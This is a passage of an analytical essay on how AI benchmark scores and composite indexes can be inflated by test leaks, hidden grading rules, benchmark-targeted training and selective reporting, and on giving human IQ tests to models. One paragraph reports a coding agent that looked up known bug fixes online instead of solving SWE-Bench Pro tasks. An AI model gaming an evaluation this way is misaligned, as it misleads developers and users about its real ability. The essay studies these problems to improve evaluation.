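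An awkward prompt can disrupt a whole ranking. Zhang and colleagues excluded the Paws-EN benchmark because its ranking of models correlated negatively with the rankings from 23 of the 24 other tests. They blame the testing software's unusual wording of the prompt. Badly worded instructions confuse people too, but they would probably not make the better students in a class tend to do worse than the others.

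### Whether models get easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency, whereas most benchmarks score a single attempt or an average over several. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 simple questions, many about pictures. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

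The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on all four attempts.

The best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt. On the strictest measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score.

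Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes completely random errors will get all 16 answers in a family right only 61% of the time. The leaders did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than with text. The best models therefore seem to have specific weaknesses, mostly in vision, more than a general tendency to fail when the wording changes.

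The differences are much larger among weaker models. In a group of 12 models from three companies, every model could solve at least 98.5% of the families when it needed to succeed only some of the time. But on the strictest measure, their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A composite that rewards occasional success would miss most of this difference. The ECI is somewhat vulnerable to this problem because it uses a model's highest result when a benchmark has several.

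The benchmark's error rates overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. This selection makes the benchmark useful for finding weaknesses.

People are not perfectly consistent either. Kelly and colleagues say that most people can complete the tasks, which is a lower standard than getting all 16 answers right. A fair comparison would give people the same four variants four times each and count their careless mistakes the same way.

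## Training aimed at benchmarks, leaked answers, and how far they move a composite

Besides making a model familiar with a format, developers can train it for a particular benchmark, let the benchmark's questions into its training data, or publish only the results that make it look good.

Suppose a benchmark consists of 100 faulty programs for models to repair. In benchmark-targeted training, the developer builds thousands of similar repair tasks and trains the model on them. The model may get better at repairing all kinds of programs, or only the kind in the benchmark. If the 100 programs and their repairs leak into the training data, perhaps by accident, the model can repeat repairs it couldn't have worked out. In selective reporting, which doesn't change the model, the developer tests several versions and publishes the best score, or doesn't mention the benchmark at all.

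### How to show that a test has leaked

Researchers have long looked for indirect signs of leaks. For example, a model may complete a test question from its first half, but the first half often gives away much of the second. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a paper from the research group GAIR, uses a stricter method on base models:

1. Show the model several solved examples and one question from the benchmark.
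2. Let it go on writing after it has answered, instead of stopping it there.
3. Compare the extra text with the rest of the test set, leaving out everything that was in the prompt.
4. Count an item as leaked only if the model has written out the whole question, all its options or context, and the reference answer. Only capital letters and spacing may differ.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash solved problem 66 of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order with their official solutions, including the original typo "examble". In another run, it answered a question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and then wrote 15 more questions, 14 of which matched the test set exactly. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having trained on the test.

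| Share of test items leaked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tencent Hy3-preview | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The method can miss leaks. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's questions with more checks and partly different official solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of its questions, but the strict rule counts only the 6.1% for which it also wrote out the matching solution. The method can also report leaks where there are none. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one can guess the other. The method counted 13% to 14% of it as leaked for each of the four models, but the researchers don't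 treat that as evidence of a leak.

### What happens to the ranking

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE fell from first place to last.

That correction is too harsh to show how good the models are, because it counts every leaked question as wrong, even if the model would have answered it correctly without the leak. On OpenBookQA, it cuts ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the questions had not leaked, so ERNIE got about 97% of those right. Hy3-preview, with no detected leak, scored 94.8% on the same test.

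If the leaked items are left out instead of marked wrong, ERNIE averages about 84 and still leads. This is probably too lenient, because a model that can reproduce 14 questions out of 15 has most likely trained on the rest of the file too.

A third possibility is to use only benchmarks with little sign of a leak. On 11 of the 20, fewer than 5% of items leaked in any of the four models. The last column below averages the published scores on those 11.

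| Model | All 20 benchmarks | Leaked items marked wrong | 11 benchmarks with few leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 83.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80.7 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 79.5 |

ERNIE's lead over the next model shrinks from 5.2 points to 3.0. The leak is real and serious, but ERNIE's fall from first to last comes mostly from how the correction works. The 11 benchmarks may also have leaked without the method detecting it, in which case ERNIE's true lead is even smaller.

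The effect of a leak is clearest on GPQA-Main, the larger set from which GPQA Diamond comes. ERNIE scored 59%, while the other three scored between 48% and 51%. ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked questions right and about 50% of the rest, so its whole advantage came from the leaked ones. The leaked questions may have been easier, but they would have to be much easier to explain a 26-point gap.

### Hidden grading rules

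Tests for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) can also leak through the program that usually grades the results. This program may check for things that aren't in the instructions. If a model reproduces those unstated rules, it has probably seen the program.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a report of November 3, 2026, Schaeffer and Räuker found signs of this in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They report that the model output hidden rules of Terminal-Bench 4.0 as if they were its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, and that its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its instructions give no vocal ranges. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro output all four ranges that the hidden program checks.

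A musician could guess sensible ranges, so a single case like that is weak evidence. Two further results are harder to explain by guessing. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted the hidden rule, the model still followed the rule. A model that had merely inferred a sensible rule should have dropped it. The GAIR researchers also repeated the comparison with both models:

| Tasks on which the model stated a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
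|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 | 1 of 63 |
| When prompted to list its instructions | 34 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

Kimi K3's results roughly indicate how often a model guesses a rule or the automatic judge detects one that isn't there. A gap as wide as nine to one would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The second row shows a larger difference, but asking a model to list instructions makes it more likely to invent some.

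Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot advertised a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If the model passed all nine of those tasks only because it knew the rules, its score should be about 14 points lower. The benchmark makes up 10% of the Artificial Analysis index, so the index would fall by 1.4 points. The true effect is probably smaller, since the model might have passed some of the nine without knowing the rules and may have failed others despite knowing them.

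Agents can also find answers during the test, without any leak into training. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's post for the coding company Cursor, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 solved tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks are real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so the fix is often on the web or in the project's own history. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had looked up the fix instead of working it out. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor restricted its internet access and removed the projects' later history. A composite score doesn't show whether a model looked up its answers or solved the problems through programming skill.

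### MaxxBench and the question of difficulty

Benchmark-targeted training is harder to prove than a leak, because the model never saw the test and can't reproduce its answers. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo tried to detect it with MaxxBench, published in October 2026. They took 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and slightly changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by asking for lowercase filenames. They then updated the official solutions and grading to match. A model that has the skills the original tasks require should also solve most of the altered ones.

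DeepSWE should have been difficult to train for. Epoch AI says the benchmark's 113 tasks were written from scratch for 91 open-source projects and never added to those projects, so that the solutions would not appear in ordinary training data. Agents attempt the tasks without internet access.

Lo and Lo found that many agents did much worse on the altered tasks. The GAIR researchers repeated the test with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. With 89 tasks, each score has a standard error of about two to five points, so both drops are probably real, but the difference in size between them could easily be chance.

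The cause of the falls is less clear, because the paper reports no check that the altered tasks were as easy as the originals. An extra requirement gives a model another way to fail. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had solved the original part of each task just as often, and met the new requirement 81% of the time, it would have scored 68%. DeepSeek would have had to meet the requirement 82% of the time to get its score. A new requirement that each model meets about four times in five would therefore explain both results without any special training.

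One could reply that lowercase filenames are a small change, and that a model able to solve 84% of long programming tasks shouldn't fail one in five changes of that size unless it is writing the solution it is used to. That argument is fair if most of the changes are as small as the example, but not if many of them altered the starting code in ways that took real work to understand.

Testing models that finished training before DeepSWE existed would settle much of this. They cannot have trained for it, so any fall in their scores would measure the added difficulty, and testers could subtract that from the falls in other models' scores. Testing people could serve the same purpose. Until someone does this, 15.8 points is best treated as an upper limit on how much familiarity with these tasks raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's score.

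### Choosing which results to publish

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) describes selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies could test many versions of a model there in private and publish only the one that did best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Reporting the highest of several versions' scores overstates that version's ability, even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions were equally good, the luckiest would score about two standard errors above its true level. With three versions, it would score about 0.85 standard errors above. Some versions will really be better, and choosing the best is ordinary product development, but the published score still includes the luck. This inflation doesn't affect the ECI directly, because its equation needs scores between 0 and 1,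 so Epoch AI leaves out ratings based on head-to-head comparisons.

Developers also choose which benchmarks to mention when they release a model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the release announcements of 139 models from 11 developers in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single announcement. A few, such as GPQA Diamond, were widely used.

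This does not prove that developers hid bad results. A company that sells a coding model has good reason to report coding tests, and Baack and colleagues did not look at the longer technical documents, where companies often publish more results. But it would be easy to hide bad results in such a system. Suppose a model's scores on ten benchmarks vary around its general level with a standard deviation of five points, and the developer publishes only the best five. Those five will average about 3.7 points above the model's general level. Combining them into a composite doesn't remove this error, because the selection biases the scores upward.

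Who runs the tests therefore matters a great deal for a composite. An index built from the scores that developers announce would have few benchmarks in common between developers, and those would be the ones that made their models look good. The ECI mostly avoids this problem because only its older benchmarks rely on developers' figures.

### What survives averaging

Averaging cannot remove errors that all the benchmarks share. Suppose each model's scores are too high by an amount with two parts. One part is the same on every benchmark and varies between models with a standard deviation of 3 index points. The other is different on every benchmark and has a standard deviation of 6. With K benchmarks, the standard deviation of the error in the average is

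√(3² + 6²/K)

The error is 6.7 points with one benchmark, 3.5 with ten and 3.1 with a hundred, and it never falls below 3 however many benchmarks the index includes.

The ECI equation makes it possible to put a rough size on the damage. Take Kimi K3.1 Pro's fall on MaxxBench as the amount of inflation and assume a slope of 0.1, which is between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The difference in estimated capability is

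[ln(0.838/0.162) − ln(0.680/0.320)] / 0.1 = (1.64 − 0.75) / 0.1 = 8.9

The model's index is about 9 points too high if every component is inflated by this much, but only about 0.9 points too high if just one of ten equally weighted components is.

| Inflated components out of ten | Error in the index | Equivalent progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 points | 3 weeks |
| 3 | 2.7 points | 10 weeks |
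| 5 | 4.4 points | 4 months |
| 10 | 8.9 points | nearly 8 months |

This estimate is approximate and depends on several assumptions. The largest error would be 11 points with WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and 4 points with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. The ECI does not weight its benchmarks equally, so one inflated test could count for more or less than a tenth. The calculation also treats the whole fall on MaxxBench as inflation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell by 6.3 points on the same scale, and if all of that came from added difficulty, only 2.6 of Kimi's 8.9 points would be inflation.

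If every model gained equally on a benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall and no model's ECI would change. An error of 9 points arises only if one model's score is inflated and the scores of the models it is compared with are not.

Inflation likewise explains part of the yearly gain of 14 points only if newer models' scores are more inflated than older ones'. If inflation had grown from zero to 9 points over two years, it would account for about a third of the rise in that time. That would be a large error, but most of the rise would remain. Much smaller errors can affect comparisons between the leading models. The top four in Epoch AI's September data were within 1.4 points of one another, so one or two inflated components could change their order.

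How far training moves a composite depends greatly on whether developers target one test or all of them. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, gives a reason to expect that they target all of them. The Artificial Analysis index had about ten public components at the time, and a company can feasibly train for all of them by building or buying environments that resemble each one. Lambert describes a market in which the leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new environments, and other companies, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount.

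However, Lambert calls it naive to think that the Chinese models owe their position only to training aimed at benchmarks. They trail far behind on some unusual tests, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but do unexpectedly well on many others that nobody would bother to train for. Training in ten environments may also teach skills that are useful elsewhere, as it did in some of the experiments on transfer between tasks. In that case, part of the higher score reflects a real gain in ability.

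Two models can swap places on a composite within days. On October 24, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Three days later, version 5 of the index put GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. An earlier version included DeepSWE, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, but version 5 doesn't. Neither model had changed, but the new tests are harder as well as mostly private, so the swing doesn't measure how inflated the earlier scores were. The hidden rules of Terminal-Bench 4.0 can't explain the swing, since that test is still in the index and would help Kimi there.

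### Open and closed models on public and private tests

Comparing open-weight and closed models gives an independent check on these figures. If developers of open-weight models prepare more for public tests than developers of closed models do, their models should score closer to the leaders on public tests than on private ones.

In a May 2026 comparison, open models were four to six months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. For each benchmark, the lag was the time between the first closed model and the first open model passing a given score, such as 50%.

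The extra lag of about four months corresponds to 5 points on the ECI at the usual rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have been four months and 8 points behind on average. At that rate of 2 points a month, the extra lag corresponds to 8 points. One inflated component adds 0.9 points and ten add 9, so both estimates, taken at face value, suggest that the inflation of open models, relative to closed ones, is spread over about half of the components or more.

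These figures call for some caution because the public and private benchmarks test different things. All three benchmarks in the comparison's "reasoning" category were private, and open models were furthest behind there, which may be just because they are weaker at reasoning. People who run private tests also often use outside hosting companies for open models, to avoid sending their questions to the developers, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Both problems would make the gap on private benchmarks too large.

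OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, which counts as private here, and the ARC-AGI questions have passed through companies' servers during testing. If closed models gained from this, the gap on private tests is again too wide. The date on which a model first passed a score is also partly guesswork, because many of the older public scores came from the developers themselves and few benchmarks had tested every important model. These weaknesses could make the gap look too wide or too narrow.

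The comparison also can't detect inflation that open and closed models share, because the lag between them stays the same if both gain equally from public tests. The four months are therefore a rough estimate of the difference between two groups of developers, and don't measure how inflated the leaders' own scores are. Epoch AI similarly warns that the gap between open and closed models on its index may be larger than it appears, because open models seem to be optimised more aggressively for benchmarks.

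### Remedies

Artificial Analysis now relies on private tests for most of its index. Private tests prevent the simplest leaks, but outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, which are common. Each time testers run the test on a closed model, they also have to send the questions to its developer and trust the company not to keep them.

A mixture of public and private questions may work better. Google DeepMind published about 20% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam and withheld the rest, according to Kelly and colleagues. Outsiders can inspect the public questions, and a model that does much better on them than on the private ones has probably trained on them. But the check is not very sensitive. With about 109 public questions and 435 private ones, the standard error of the difference is nearly two points for a model that gets 97% right, so a gap would have to be about four points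 to stand out from chance, and such a model can gain at most three.

New questions solve the problem of leaked answers only until they leak too. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites leaks into training data, among other faults, and recommends SWE-Bench Pro, which turned out to have many broken tasks of its own.

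VentureBeat reports that the main American companies' models were within 30 points of one another on SWE-Bench Pro, but spanned 70 points on DeepSWE, which came next. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% to zero. VentureBeat reads this as a sign that some mid-range models had scored higher than they deserved on the older test. But a harder test would also bring weak models down to zero, and a hard enough one would do so to every model. GPT-5.5, which led the first DeepSWE results with 70%, came out in late April 2026. MaxxBench appeared on October 20, so doubts about DeepSWE arose in less than six months.

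The new version of FrontierCode shows how hard it is to separate freshness from difficulty. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives these scores on the old and new tasks:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

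The new tasks are much larger, with official solutions that change 89% more lines of code, so all six models' scores were bound to fall. If the tasks were only harder, with the same slope, the ECI equation would predict that every model loses about the same amount on the index scale. But the drops were very unequal. At a slope of 0.1, Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4 points and SWE-2 lost 12. Either some models' scores on the old tasks were inflated, or the new tasks better distinguish strong models from weaker ones. The second explanation, a steeper slope, could account for most of the pattern. It could not explain why SWE-2 fell from third to last, though SWE-2 had led the three models below it by only about three points.

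Altering existing questions, as MaxxBench does, avoids part of this problem because most of each task stays the same. The altered questions still need a control for difficulty, and like new questions written in an old style, they can fail to detect shallow generalization.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) kept the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but graded them more strictly. A language model wrote tests for parts of the code that the existing tests ignored. It then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that still passed, and added tests to catch them. This made the grading stricter for 251 of the 500 tasks and rejected about a fifth of the solutions that had passed. The top five agents lost 14.56 points on average, about as much as the two models lost on MaxxBench, and every agent in the top 30 changed rank. Because the old tests accepted wrong solutions, inflation of this size need not come from training. Some of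 the new tests may be too strict, though, and reject solutions that a programmer would accept.

Leak-adjusted scores take little work to produce because they need no new questions. A single adjusted score is misleading, as the treatment of ERNIE shows, but a low and a high estimate are useful as bounds. Marking the leaked items wrong gives the low estimate, and leaving them out gives the high one. For ERNIE the bounds are about 69 and 84, which are too far apart to rank it against the other models. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash they are about 76 and 78.

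The bigger limitation is that the method needs a base model that continues text freely. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the base models behind their leading products, so outsiders can't run this check on the models at the top of the index. If composites subtracted points for leaks, they would mainly penalise developers who release their base models.

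## Giving human intelligence tests to AI models

Some testers give models intelligence tests designed for people and report the result as an IQ. These tests are short, and most readers know roughly what an IQ of 100 or 130 means. But that meaning comes from research on people, and a model can reach the same score with very different abilities.

### Tracking AI's two tests

The best-known results come from Tracking AI, a website founded by Maxim Lott. Lott began with the public test of Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of a society for people with high IQs. The test has 35 matrix puzzles, similar to Raven's. Models failed when he showed them the pictures, but he noticed that GPT-4 sometimes applied the right logic to a picture it had misread. He therefore described the puzzles in words, to test the models' reasoning separately from their vision. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), he explains that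 each description had to be precise enough for a clever blind person to draw the puzzle.

GPT-4 did too badly to get a score when it was given the questions as pictures. When it was given them in words, it averaged 13 right answers over two attempts, which corresponds to an IQ of 85. Mensa Norway gives no scores below 85, so Lott extended the scale downwards at 3 points per question. On the extended scale, random guessing earns an IQ of 63.5. A person with that IQ can usually hold a conversation, but a program that only picks letters at random can get the same score.

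The questions are public, so models may have trained on them. Lott therefore wrote new ones and kept them offline. OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the 35 public questions right and kept its lead over other models on the new questions, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*.

Scores on both tests have since risen a lot. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 offline, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 150 on the public test, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives July 2026 offline scores of 136 for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, 130 for Claude Fable 5, and between about 117 and 123 for GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude Opus 4.8. No language model had previously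 scored above 130 offline.

The public test can probably no longer distinguish the best models. If each correct answer adds 3 IQ points, even at the top of the scale, a perfect score gives an IQ of about 151, so a model that scores 150 can barely score any higher.

### What the gap between the tests shows

At 3 points per question, o3's 20-point gap amounts to about seven questions out of 35. o3 may have seen the public questions or their answers, but a harder offline test would produce the same gap. CryptoSlate calls the offline test harder, whereas *AI took a huge leap in IQ* describes it as designed to match the Mensa test in difficulty. Testers could check this by giving both tests to people who had seen neither. If those people also scored 20 points lower offline, difficulty would explain the whole gap.

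A small gap would not rule out preparation either. A model trained on thousands of other matrix puzzles could do well on both tests without having seen any of their questions, much as Olmo 3 did on story puzzles it had not seen.

The rise in offline scores is more informative. GPT-5.6 scored as high offline as o3 had on the public test 15 months earlier, and exposure to the public questions can't easily explain a 20-point gain on unpublished ones. Some offline questions may have leaked during testing, but models have more likely become better at this kind of puzzle, through either practice or a more general improvement.

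### Why human norms may not carry over

Putting a picture puzzle into words changes the test. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) reports that the top ten models in Tracking AI's June 2025 ranking were all text-only, and that models working from pictures ranked lower. That difference has disappeared for at least one family of models, GPT-5.6, whose vision and text versions both scored 136. However, the norms come from people who saw pictures, and people did much worse on the text version of Haznitrama and colleagues' picture puzzles. Without human results on Lott's verbal descriptions, nobody can tell what IQ a given number of right answers represents.

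It is also unclear what a model's score predicts. A person who scores 136 on matrix puzzles is 2.4 standard deviations above average. If such scores correlate at 0.5 with some other ability, the best guess is that this person is 1.2 standard deviations above average in that ability, or at 118 on the IQ scale. The correlation comes from studies of people, so the same guess about a model is justified only if the two abilities are also correlated among models. The very weak correlation that Haznitrama and colleagues found between picture puzzles and standard benchmarks hints that they may not be, but the study covered only ten models.

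Vocabulary tests can work for people and not for models. People who grow up in the same society come across many of the same words, so those who know more of them tend to learn more from what they hear and read. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes an early ChatGPT that got full marks for defining words such as "gadget" and the maximum on two other verbal subtests. That is good evidence of a large vocabulary but weak evidence of an ability to learn quickly. Such tests therefore probably lack measurement invariance between people and models.

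*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models on most of the subtests of an earlier Wechsler adult test, leaving out those that require drawing or writing by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 in verbal comprehension (99.9th percentile) but 81 in perceptual reasoning (10th percentile). The other five scored below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning, although the models' verbal and working-memory scores were often at or above the 99th.

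Claude's 64-point advantage in verbal over perceptual scores would be extremely rare in a person. If the two scores correlate at 0.6 in people, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 13.4 points, and about one person in a million would have a verbal advantage that large. Claude's two scores average 113, which would suggest a fairly bright person but doesn't accurately describe either ability.

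Newer models still perform unevenly. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote harder tests and gave them to models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one test, models had to work out which shapes would balance a scale, given several other balanced scales. The researchers presented the same equations in words or as a picture. Models came close to mastering the version in words but improved much more slowly on the pictures. They made slow progress at spotting what was missing from an image, too. The researchers suspect that a limitation in how the models work explains the visual weakness, but they also mention a possible shortage of visual training data, and their results cannot distinguish between the two.

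### Puzzles that people find easy

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the company's surprise that GPT‑5.6 Sol did badly on these games, even though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. No single IQ fits both results, because one high enough for the proof would also predict easy success at the games.

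The gap closed within months. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model's predecessor scored 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from step to step. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

OpenAI tripled GPT‑5.6 Sol's score by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions, so part of the original gap came from the test conditions. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it has written from one move to the next. Which score matters more depends on how people will use the model.

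A high score on these puzzles doesn't necessarily mean the same thing for an AI model as for a person. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a small program with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public questions of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, though it wasn't built to hold a conversation or define a word. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 87.22% in the ARC-AGI-2 contest with an open model. Several agents wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle, and another revised their answers. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices, so the score measures a system built for the contest more than the model inside it.

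### Ten abilities with equal weights

One alternative to a single IQ is to score each ability separately. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities based on decades of factor analysis, and make each worth ten points:

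| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The AGI score measures breadth, not a general factor. Storing memories makes up a tenth of the score, but both models scored zero on it, and an ability with no variation in scores could not load on any factor in a factor analysis of such models. The equal weights reflect a decision about what general intelligence should include. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes the theory of human abilities, which arose independently of AI, from adapting the tests and choosing the weights, which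 are discretionary steps that researchers should disclose.

In a plain sum, high scores can also hide failures. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead penalises imbalance with averages that give more weight to low scores. For two abilities at 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean is 30% and the harmonic mean is 18%. Fourati averages the results across this whole range of methods, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (a point above the published total) to 24%.

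That figure depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny constant and gets 16% for GPT-5. Replacing it with 1% would give about 39%. The table of ten abilities avoids this problem and is more useful than either total.

The ranking of the newest models also depends on which abilities are tested. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On Epoch AI's separate software engineering index, Claude leads by 167 to 164.

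### Four abilities and human baselines

The four-axis version of the ECI estimates several abilities from the data. It also includes groups of people as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities (θ), and each benchmark has four loadings (a), a difficulty (d) and a guessing rate (c):

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

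The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks most closely tied to it: fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and legacy question answering (older tests).

With four axes, the index can rank people higher on puzzles and models higher on science. It predicted held-out scores far better than a one-axis version, by about 1,000 ± 33 on the researchers' measure of predictive fit. Some of that gain probably comes from including people, whose strengths differ greatly from those of models, so it doesn't show that an index of models alone would need four axes.

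In late August 2026, the best models scored higher than every human group on science tests. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the best model scored 94.6% and domain experts scored 81.2%. The researchers attribute this lead more to broad recall than to research skill. On abstract puzzles, the best models probably did better than the average person but worse than experts.

These estimates rest on only 6% of the possible scores, and different runs of the same calculation at first produced different axes. To get consistent axes, the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those four the best models were still below the average person on puzzles.

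The researchers projected that models would match domain experts on the puzzle axis by spring 2027, but this may happen sooner. ARC-AGI-2 is one of the benchmarks that define this axis, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in its yearly contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25%, although contest entries are specialised systems.

### Human tests as a way to rank models

A test doesn't need human norms to rank models usefully, and Lott defends his ranking by saying it helps him decide which models to try. The July 2026 results broadly agree with the ECI, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near the top of both. Their order was reversed on the ECI, but the gap between their ECI scores was much smaller than the margin of error. A short puzzle test is also cheap to run, and anyone can try the public version to see what it involves.

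Short tests do give coarse rankings. If the offline test uses the same scale as the public one, the six-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 amounts to two questions. In 2024, Lott also published the number of questions each model got right and how often it would beat a random guesser. Ranking the models by those figures gives much the same order and avoids implying that a model has the abilities of a person with the same IQ.

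## Whether composite scores predict performance on new tasks

Defenders of IQ tests rely heavily on what the scores predict outside the test, such as school grades and, more weakly, job performance. The same standard can apply to composite scores for AI models. An index that predicted how well models do on new tasks would be useful even if nobody knew what caused the general factor behind it.

### What counts as a successful prediction

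To test an index's predictive validity, researchers fit it to some results, use it to predict the results they left out, and measure the error. Predicting one model's missing score on a benchmark that many other models have been tested on is fairly easy. Predicting scores on a benchmark that the index has never included is harder, and predicting how well a model will do someone's job is harder still.

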